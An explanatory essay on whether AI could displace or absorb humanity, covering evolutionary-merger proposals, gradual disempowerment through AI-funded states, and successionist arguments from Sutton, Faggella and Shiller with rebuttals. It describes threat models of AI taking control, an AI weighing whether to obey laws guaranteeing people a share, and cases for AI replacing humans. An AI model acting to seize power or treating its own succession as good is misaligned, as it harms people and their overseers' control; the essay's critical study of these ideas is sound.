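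Working horses had a comparative advantage too. The economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. He says there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Unlike horses, people can vote and own land and shares. Someone who owned part of the AI economy could live well without a wage, so ownership and taxes might protect people where comparative advantage didn't. But both depend on AI, or whoever controls it, respecting people's property. Ricardo's argument assumes that the stronger side buys what it wants rather than taking it, but European settlers in North America traded with the people who lived there and also took their land.

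### Could people and AI become one individual?

Two populations can interact in ways other than competition. In a major evolutionary transition, separate reproducing units become parts of a larger one, or a new kind of evolving unit appears. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies.

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion piece in PNAS by the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, proposes that people and AI might do something similar. Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI spread across the world's institutions that advises people, passes on their messages and learns from them, but doesn't copy itself. Competition would favour AI that was good at coordinating people. Eventually people might supply reproduction, energy and bodies, while the AI became the centre for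 handling information. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn of a possible transition.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a paper by two biologists published by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes several trends as early signs that humans and AI are merging. AI already influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how they behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These trends show that AI influences people, but television and the car also changed whom people married. To form an evolutionary individual, humans and AI would have to reproduce and pass on traits as a unit.

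Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how a merger could start. Rules imposed from outside can make two separate things evolve as a unit before they have any tendency to do so. In an experiment by his colleagues, red and green bacteria lived together in 60 small wells. Every two days the researchers picked 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green cells took over everywhere within 35 rounds. When they picked the communities with the most even mix of colours, both kinds survived, because selection between communities overcame the green cells' advantage within each one.

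Rainey suggests that a law could do the same for people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Families would differ in their combination of person and AI, and these differences would affect how many children they had. The children would inherit both parts. AI devices depend on people from the start, and people would come to depend on them as selection continued. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what parents passed on.

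He calls such transitions "imminently realizable", but they would probably be very slow. Suppose 1% of families have a type of AI that leads them to have 10% more children than other families. Even if every child kept the family's type of AI, these families' share of the population would take about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, to reach half. Companies currently replace their models every few months and often give everyone the same update, which would erase the inherited differences that selection needs. A law could forbid such updates, but people would have to keep it in force for centuries while AI elsewhere kept improving.

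Rainey's later work looks at where the parts come from. The two microbes that merged had separate origins, while AI is something that humans made. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, uses "autogenic" for transitions in which a lineage produces a new component and then absorbs it into its own reproduction. He considers three arrangements:

- AI persists and changes how humans evolve, but doesn't reproduce. Today's models broadly fit this description. No new individual appears, because the combination of people and AI leaves no offspring.
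- AI systems reproduce as lineages of their own and become partners of humans, as in a biological symbiosis. The partners' interests might diverge, so each would need ways to keep the other in line.
- Children inherit AI from their parents, as in the device example. Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that began in the cells of one animal and now spreads between animals, evolving as a separate lineage. Rainey uses such cancers to show that a new evolving population can arise inside an existing organism and remain harmful to it.

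Rainey's most plausible example is businesses, which vary and compete but don't usually have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and selection could act on firms far faster than on families. Rainey expects that such firms would choose, train and keep people based on how well they complied with the AI's routines.

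Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives evolve as units without thinking as units. People and AI could therefore become a single evolutionary individual without sharing a mind. Shi describes five levels of integration, from people using AI as a tool to people and AI sharing memories that both can use and revise. People already commonly use AI as a tool and an aid to thought, and stable two-way routines are emerging, but nobody has shown that the fifth level exists.

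### Does the absorbed partner keep any autonomy?

The merger that Rainey and Hochberg take as their main precedent was very unequal. One partner, an archaeon, gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's usable energy. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left. They contain more than a thousand kinds of protein, and the nucleus holds the instructions for all but 13.

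The bacterium that became mitochondria now has descendants in almost every animal and plant cell. By the measure Lo and Zhao use for people, which is how many of them there are, mitochondria are very successful. But they can't leave the cell or live without the proteins that the nucleus provides, so they have lost almost all control over their own affairs.

An absorbed partner, such as the mitochondrion, can still evolve traits that work against the whole organism where their evolutionary interests differ, but the organism tends to evolve ways of suppressing them. In most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through seeds, so pollen doesn't help them spread. In many species, some mitochondria carry mutations that stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it with more resources for seeds. Genes in the nucleus have often evolved to restore pollen production.

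Rainey concludes that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combination of humans and AI would not depend on where its parts came from. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information would tend to gain control. That could still be the human part, particularly if people kept deciding what the AI passed on, but evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee it.

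Hochberg is calmer about such a change, which he describes in the Max Planck Institute's account as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. That fairly describes the new individuals, but not so much how their parts fared. People could lose their plans for the future, which bacteria presumably never had. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want to steer the process so that people and AI cooperate and humans keep their agency.

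Unlike the bacterium, people could set terms before they became unable to leave, such as keeping the skills to live without AI and the right to disconnect from it. But biological partners have usually become more dependent as each lost abilities that the other supplied. A person who kept practising those skills might do worse, in the meantime, than a neighbour who let the AI do everything.

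## Could people lose power without any AI seeking it?

Someone who lets AI do everything will lose skills, and probably influence, even if the AI isn't seeking any. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI deceiving anyone or seizing anything. In their account, firms, governments and families use AI in place of people because it is better or cheaper, and the institutions people rely on gradually stop serving them.

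Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and give two reasons. People control these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, so those who run them have a reason to treat people tolerably even when nobody forces them to. English kings called parliaments largely because they wanted taxes. Charles I ruled without one for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him short of money. People easily overlook how much this need protects them, because every society so far has needed people.

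If AI does the work instead, economies and states need people less, and people's deliberate controls over them weaken too. A boycott, for example, has little effect if the people boycotting have no money to spend. Economies and states may then drift away from what people want. They already reward some things that harm people, such as apps that keep children up all night, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one system spread to others, since a firm that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that make it even richer. Eventually people can't command resources or influence what happens, and they can't regain the power they lost.

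| | What it has needed from people | How AI could remove the need | What people would lose | Effect on the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending out of wages | AI does the work, and firms sell more to each other | Wages, strikes and boycotts | Owners of AI have more money for lobbying and media |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | AI firms pay the taxes, and AI does the policing and paperwork | The threat to withhold money or service | Laws favour the firms that fund the state |
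| Culture | People to make ideas, notice them and pass them on | AI writes, recommends and reads | Protection from ideas that ruin their followers | Voters and customers learn about the world from AI |

The row on culture is the most speculative. A sect that told its followers to stop eating wouldn't last, because ideas have always needed living people to carry them. If AI systems passed ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading while harming everyone who believed it. So far, there is little evidence of this beyond oddities such as the lobster religion on Moltbook.

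AI could weaken people's power without replacing everyone. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nineteenth-century motors replaced muscles, while electric communication made human brains more useful. Far more people then found work processing information for large organisations. They formed a literate middle class, which he thinks may have helped democracy spread. AI threatens those jobs and could leave larger organisations in the hands of fewer people.

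### A state that lives on AI

A government that spends $100 billion a year might get $80 billion of it by taxing people's wages and spending. A week-long general strike would then cost it about $1.5 billion in tax. A school programme that cost $5 billion and raised people's later earnings by $20 billion would pay for itself, because at a tax rate of 30% it would bring in $6 billion.

Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. The government gets $80 billion from AI firms and only $10 billion from taxing people's wages and spending. A week-long strike now costs it $0.2 billion. The same school programme raises earnings by only $4 billion and brings in $1.2 billion, while $5 billion spent on power stations for data centres might bring in $6 billion. The finance minister may still want to build schools, but she no longer has a budgetary reason to do so. If the AI firms threaten to leave,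 she has to listen, because they provide most of the government's revenue.

Voters could still insist on schools, but they would have to rely on their votes alone. Previously, the government's need for money also gave it a reason to provide schools.

Tax lawyers already worry about the first part of this story. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that displaced workers stop paying payroll taxes and that the AI systems replacing them are not taxable persons. A government could instead tax the revenue of the firms that supply the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests such a levy in a model where firms respond by supplying less AI. Output settled at about 78% of its untaxed level. The levy raised 5–25% less than it would have if firms hadn't responded, but tax revenue kept rising with the tax rate. A British levy would also raise the same amount whether the servers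 were in Britain or abroad.

These results are reassuring about public finances but less so about people's power, because the easier it is to tax AI, the more easily a government could do without tax revenue from people.

### What do oil states show?

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get their income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxes. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s that such governments are less accountable to their people because they don't depend on them for revenue.

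Much of the evidence supports them. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no autocracy with a high oil income per person had successfully become a democracy since 1960. He also cites a combined analysis of 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. In a field experiment in Indonesia, people in a "taxation" group began to monitor officials more closely, while people in a "windfall" group didn't. The effect of oil on autocracies seems to have appeared only in the late 1970s, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. This fits the theory, because much of the money had gone to those companies until then.

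Other researchers doubt that oil is to blame. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic tendency for oil to prop up autocracies. Andersen and Ross replied that studying such a long period hid the change in the 1970s, and that the result reversed once the analysis allowed for a different effect after 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an oil state, since Ross classes Mexico's oil wealth as modest.

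The best-supported finding is that oil helps existing autocracies last. It is unclear whether oil weakens democracies, and Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and remains one. The comparison with oil therefore only weakly supports the idea that AI revenue would undermine a healthy democracy. It more strongly supports the fear that a government that no longer answered to its voters would be hard to bring back under control.

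Many Saudi citizens live comfortably on a share of the oil money while having almost no say in how they are governed. Disempowerment could feel like that for a long time. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, claims that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

AI states would differ from oil states in at least two ways. An oil kingdom still needs soldiers and officials, and it spends money partly to keep its citizens quiet. If AI did the policing, the government could stop that spending. But AI firms might need customers at home, whereas oil states sell mostly to foreigners. The government would then have a reason to make sure its citizens had money to spend, at least until the firms sold mainly to each other.

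### Two countries run by AI

Competition between countries might also put a government that looked after its people at a disadvantage. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's every pleasure, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology. The second country becomes more powerful and might take over the first, then eventually dispose of its own people as well.

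Whether this would happen depends heavily on how the cost of caring for people grows. Suppose both countries start with the same output and invest whatever they don't spend on people, at a return of 10% a year. If the devoted country always spends 20% of its output on people, it grows by 8% a year. If its rival always spends 2%, it grows by 9.8%. After a century, the rival's economy is about five times as large.

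Now suppose one country spends a fixed amount on its people each year, equal to 20% of its first-year output, while its rival spends a fixed 2%. As the economies grow, these amounts become trivial, and the rival never gets more than 22.5% ahead. The thought experiment therefore works best if the cost of looking after people grows as fast as the economy. That could happen if their numbers or wants kept growing, or if they lived on land that had become very valuable. Lo and Zhao's helpful AI lineages fall behind for a similar reason, because helping always takes the same share of their growth.

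The thought experiment also assumes that the stronger country could attack without losing too much. Small countries often survive beside large ones because they have allies and wars are expensive, though a big enough lead in weapons could change that. The two governments might also agree to limit their use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues think limits would need an international agreement, because a country that limited its use alone would face pressure from its rivals.

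Healthy, educated people helped to make countries with generous welfare states rich. The thought experiment removes that advantage, so those countries' success may be less encouraging than it seems. This is why Scientific American advises people to stay economically relevant. The article also raises the hope that people might keep a niche of their own, as bacteria did after animals evolved. But bacteria could already feed themselves, while people in the devoted country might have forgotten how.

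### Could people vote themselves a share?

An obvious answer is to tax AI and give everyone some of the proceeds, or a stake in AI firms. Pensioners are the best evidence that this could work. Most have stopped working, so they can't strike, but they vote, and governments in rich countries pay them large sums every year.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that if redistribution left everyone living on government payments, their welfare would depend on the government staying responsive just when they had lost other ways to put pressure on it. Pensioners also rely on government payments, but they are safer than they look because workers expect to grow old and don't want to support their own parents alone. Owners of AI firms wouldn't expect to become unemployed workers, so they wouldn't have the same personal stake in keeping the payments going.

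*Position* recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. This would help, but a later government could still change the law. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money. The dividend survived, and Alaskans could vote against politicians who cut it. They might not have been able to defend it without meaningful elections.

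*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes when such laws can last. If an AI would lose 6% of its output without people and another 5% by fighting them, a law guaranteeing people a share of that output could hold only while people needed less than 11%. Once people have lost that leverage, only another AI that cared about people, or some constraint inside the first one, could enforce the law. The paper is about an AI deciding whether to obey, but a government or a group of owners that no longer needed the public would face much the same calculation.

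### Would aligned AI defend people?

Aligned AI could still serve some people at the expense of others. A company's AI could be honest and obedient while replacing the staff and writing the company's case for lower taxes. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, therefore warns that preventing AI from scheming against people might not stop them from losing power, or even dying out.

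Everyone could have an AI of their own, though. It could read a 900-page bill, explain how the bill would affect its user's income and organise opposition with thousands of others. This could help a great deal while people still had votes and money to use. It would help less once they had lost that leverage, because even very good advice and representation can't make those in power need them.

AI police might also refuse to attack peaceful protesters, as human soldiers sometimes have. That would restore one of the most important checks on a government. But people would then rely on the AI to judge which orders to refuse, which is partway to willingly handing power to a benevolent AI.

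### How far have work and decisions moved to AI?

Institutions may change too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

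Figures from late 2026 partly support them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

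Adoption has been much more gradual. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

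None of these figures measures a loss of power. An agent can pass a freelance test even if no client has replaced a freelancer. A business survey may count a firm where someone uses AI to tidy up emails the same as a firm where AI decides whom to hire. Kulveit and colleagues want to know more about AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes, as a share of the total. It would also help to know how often managers overrule the AI and whether they could run the firm for a month without it.

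Better information exists about where people get their facts. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21% of US adults told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll doesn't show whether AI's answers changed anyone's vote.

Slow adoption gives people time, but it isn't an objection to a theory about gradual change. A parliament that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take ten years to regulate the firms that adopted it in one year. And Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the bottlenecks that slow adoption, for example by making drug testing faster. That might save many lives, but thousands of equally sensible reforms could still leave people with much less influence than before.

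In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may organise, and the conflict could begin before the most powerful AI arrives. He thinks the future could branch or reverse instead of following a steady decline.

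This is a good criticism of any forecast that people will lose power without resisting. But much of the power of past protest movements came from workers who could stop the trains or close the mines. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, before AI replaced such workers, when many people might not yet see a reason to resist. A violent conflict could also speed up the loss of power if it frightened a government into buying AI police.

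### How it could end

People could lose power in this way and still live well. They might even keep their formal authority, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The British monarch still approves every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused one since 1708.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. If people's total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, a 60% share of all income would fall to 1.2%. People would be richer but have little economic influence, which is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if they can no longer secure what they need. For example, if AI firms bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, that doubled income would buy only a fifth as much of either.

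Humanity could go extinct without any AI intending it, if people could no longer afford food and nobody with power had a reason to provide it.

Gradual disempowerment could begin without selfish AI and still produce it later. If AI-run firms bought most AI services and other AI systems inspected those services, people would no longer select which systems spread, and systems might spread whether or not they were good for people. Traits that helped those firms but harmed people could then become more common.

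## Would it be good or bad for AI to replace humanity?

Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent a future in which people lose their influence, and perhaps their lives, because nobody with power needs them any more. Successionists would accept humanity's disappearance if something better took its place. Successionists and their opponents disagree mostly about whether replacement would be good, since many people who dread it also think it likely.

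### Who wants AI to succeed humanity?

Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children", and successionists still use the image. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes a passage in which Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because he sees future machines as "ourselves in more potent form". On this view, humanity hands over to machines as retiring parents hand over to their children.

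The best-known scientist to defend succession today is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error with rewards). Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk Sutton gave in Toronto in 2023. Sutton thought it was arrogant to assume that human goals were the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He thought some of them, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google replied that there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. The moa, a flightless bird that people in New Zealand hunted to extinction, is a fairly clear exception.

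In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued for succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

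Sutton concluded that power would inevitably pass to AI or to humans enhanced by AI. He acknowledged that this could go badly and said that any change should be voluntary. At other times he has sounded more certain that it would be good. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", and *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) recommends meeting it with courage and pride.

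Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would rather it controlled the future than humanity did. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella asked the audience to think of humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and to consider whether AI might carry it further. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI models had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

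Samuel says this view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. She reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with staff of think tanks that shape US policy. She also notes that the investor Marc Andreessen has named leaders of effective accelerationism among his "patron saints". That movement, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, wants AI to develop as fast as possible and has no particular loyalty to biological life. But neither attending a symposium nor wanting faster AI implies support for human extinction. Faggella himself told one speaker, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that the symposium was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Torres would count far more people as supporters, but only by including those who hope to become posthuman themselves.

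### Is AI the next stage of evolution?

Sutton told Patel that the universe has had four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work. A designed mind could understand and change its own workings, and design further minds. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this stage.

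Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, retells a similar scheme from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In this scheme, insects live mostly by their genes, humans can also learn and pass on ideas, and machines could redesign their hardware as well as their software. Shapiro once believed this made humanity a stepping stone. He no longer does, but he still finds it compelling that no law of engineering keeps humans ahead of machines.

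That last point seems right, but it concerns only what machines could do. Natural selection doesn't steadily produce better forms of life, as Boudry and Friederich point out, so a later stage needn't be a better one. Tapeworms, for example, evolved from free-living worms and lost their guts because an animal that lives in another's intestine doesn't need a gut. They are very good at living there, but nobody thinks that made it good for them to replace their ancestors.

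Even if the universe had a direction, it wouldn't follow that people should help it along. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but nobody has a duty to make that happen sooner. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he noticed writers sliding from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be.

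Verdon's version is especially exposed to this objection. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and he wants his movement to speed this up. But a forest fire also turns a lot of energy into entropy. *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, describes what would happen if someone maximised several scientific-sounding values. Maximising entropy would produce a thinly spread cloud of gas, and maximising complexity, by one standard measure, would produce random noise. Faggella says a worthy successor would have more "potentia", a word of his own, but this avoids such counterexamples only because nobody can calculate how much potentia anything has.

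One commenter on the essay defends Faggella, reading him as asking what kind of process people should want to shape the future, while leaving open whether AI should replace them. The question about process is sensible, and anyone who prefers democracy to dictatorship has already started to answer it, but it is far from a reason to hand the Earth over to AI.

Sutton's four steps don't show that succession is good, even though they don't depend on a cosmic direction. Patel accepted all four and still worried. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind he was getting. The steps are also less certain than Sutton makes them sound. Countries have restricted some technologies without a world government, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And if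 succession were inevitable, it would be odd to ask people to promote it.

### Could AI successors have better lives?

The most careful case for replacement is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument starts with two assumptions and doesn't appeal to the universe. The first is that people will be able to make artificial minds that are like natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and the capacity for joy. The second is that they will be able to leave out human vices and weaknesses, such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and ageing.

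Shiller then argues that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle. The point about who will exist addresses a famous puzzle. A large change in climate policy would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two entirely different people would exist. Those born into a hotter world couldn't complain that the policy had harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think it wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain. Shiller says they must therefore be comparing how well off different possible populations would be, without asking whether any one person is worse off. But then it's hard to see why they should care only about avoiding worse futures and not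 about bringing about better ones.

His second reason is that almost every large policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so people could hardly do anything if only the bad effects counted.

Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible, resources are limited, and artificial beings could do more with the same land and energy. He concludes that once such beings are possible, people should arrange their own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or have fewer and fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not call this a duty. He thinks it would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, and anyone who wanted a human baby could have one.

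Shiller answers three objections:

- *Imperfection makes life meaningful.* Artificial beings could have imperfections too, and their makers could choose the ones that help. It would be a strange coincidence if humans happened to have exactly the right amount of cancer.
- *People could improve themselves instead.* It would probably be easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair a body that evolution never made for repair. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.
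- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial beings could be far more varied. If human diversity is valuable in itself, a token number of people in small communities would provide it.

Shiller concedes more in the last answer than he seems to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth could support either 10 billion people with an average well-being of 5 or 100 billion artificial beings with an average of 9. Total well-being would be 50 billion in the first case and 900 billion in the second. If people kept 1% of the resources, there would be 100 million humans and 99 billion artificial beings, with a total well-being of 891.5 billion, which is less than 1% below the maximum. So even on Shiller's own terms, nearly all the benefit comes from creating the artificial beings rather than from getting rid of the last humans. If the artificial beings could live in space, people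 might not have to give up much land either.

His comparison with ordinary parents is also weaker than it looks. He borrows the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. That principle is controversial, and it covers only a couple's own possible children. If a clinic told a couple that a stranger's embryo would probably grow up happier than any child of theirs, few people would think less of them for having their own. Shiller needs a reason to think that humanity's preference for its own descendants is different.

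In a footnote, Shiller says it's about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial beings, since wild animals suffer so much. Some readers will admire his consistency, while others will take this as evidence of a mistake earlier in the argument, and Shiller accepts that his paper can be read that way. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false assumption, and he suggests questioning whether people could make such minds or know that they had, whether human value is replaceable, and how much people owe to future generations.

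Some successionists say that AI would be morally better than humans, as well as happier. But moral superiority is a reason to give someone influence, as when a town chooses a fair-minded judge, not a reason to replace everyone else. A very good AI would also care what people wanted, so it would probably refuse to replace humanity if most people objected.

### Are AIs humanity's children?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people fear AI because they mistake it for a rival alien. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". Natural selection favours helping one's descendants even when they are very different, he says, so any evolved instinct to fight them for being strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

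The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes this passage and argues that Hanson misses a basic distinction between kinds of descent. A daughter inherits her parents' genes, while an AI trained on human writing inherits some of their culture. Kin selection favours helping the daughter but not the AI, so a person who gave up having children in order to help AI would, in evolutionary terms, be more like a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo. Even if evolution did favour AI successors, that would not make them good, any more than it makes cuckoos good.

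Hanson has a better argument that doesn't depend on genes. In a 2012 comment, which LessWrong reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he took a warning about AI and replaced "AI" with "descendant". In the altered version, unless people program their descendants to preserve what people value, those descendants may destroy it incidentally. Hanson said that parents have worried since ancient times about descendants who could have more power and different values, and that it hardly mattered whether those descendants were machines or meat.

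He is right that human values will change. A Roman senator would be appalled by a modern city, and everyone alive today may be appalled by the people of a thousand years from now. The fair comparison is therefore between AI values and the values humans will eventually have, which nobody knows.

Even so, a LessWrong reader replied that generations disagree about which god to worship and whom it is all right to kill, while an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. The reader was half joking in treating the human disagreements as trivial, but was serious that an AI's values could differ from ours far more than one generation's differ from another's. The Roman senator and the modern city-dweller both love their children, dislike pain and enjoy a good dinner because they have similar bodies and brains, whatever their education. An AI has no such shared biology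 to give it these values if its training goes wrong.

Human generations also overlap. Parents have about twenty years to bring up a child who starts out helpless, and by the time the child has any power, many other adults can restrain it. Patel told Sutton that parents shouldn't try to decide that their son will be president, but they do teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

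Being family doesn't settle who should have power, either. Patel remarked that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over the country. Sutton said that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or to see them as alien and be horrified. But if this is a choice, calling AIs offspring can't be a reason to trust them, and people would first need to find out what the AIs were like.

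Most parents hope to know their adult children for decades, and a son who wanted them to die soon so that he could have their house would have turned out badly. The comparison of AI to children is therefore also a poor reason to think that humans must make way for it.

### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970 to compare indifference to animals with racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. A successionist can argue that if it's wrong to ignore a pig's pain because the pig isn't human, it would also be wrong to ignore the pain of a mind made of silicon.

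This is a good argument for taking AI's interests seriously, if it has any, but it doesn't show that people must be neutral about whether humanity survives. A mother who spends her savings on her daughter's operation needn't think that other children's lives matter less, though it would be wrong for her to steal another child's medicine. This kind of partiality seems to be part of love and loyalty, and most of us would see its absence as a defect rather than a moral improvement.

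The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something similar for the whole species in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent aliens, wiser than humans, who come to manage the Earth and conclude that it would be better without us. He thought that a person who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would be making a mistake, since people don't need an impartial justification for caring about one another. Samuel argues more simply in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

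Shiller regards attachments like these as biases, similar to favouring one's own race or sex. Racists have indeed defended favouring their own race in much the same way as others defend partiality towards humanity. One difference is that a racist typically wants to subordinate other races, while someone who wants humanity to continue need only want it to have a place in the future. The preference would be a bias of the kind Shiller describes if people took it to justify torturing conscious machines for fun.

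*Alignment and succession* illustrates the case for attachment with a forest. A "forest successionist" offers to replace a real forest with plastic plants and drones that provide more of whatever visitors say they like, such as greenness and birdsong. Visitors can't list everything that would be lost, but that doesn't make the offer a good one. A commenter objected that plastic would obviously be worse, and designed a much better forest, with redwood-sized trees, walkways in the canopy, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. Another pointed out that few people would want every forest to stay exactly as it is. Both complaints are fair, but the commenter who designed the better forest didn't want to replace all the others with it.

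The essay then recommends a certain territoriality, meaning that people may defend their place in the world without first proving that they would make the best use of it. A commenter replied that AIs could be territorial too, in which case the principle would favour whoever was stronger. That would be true if partiality were anyone's only principle. But combined with ordinary rules against taking what belongs to others, it gives people who are already here a claim that newcomers lack, just as a tenant has a claim to her flat even if someone more interesting wants it.

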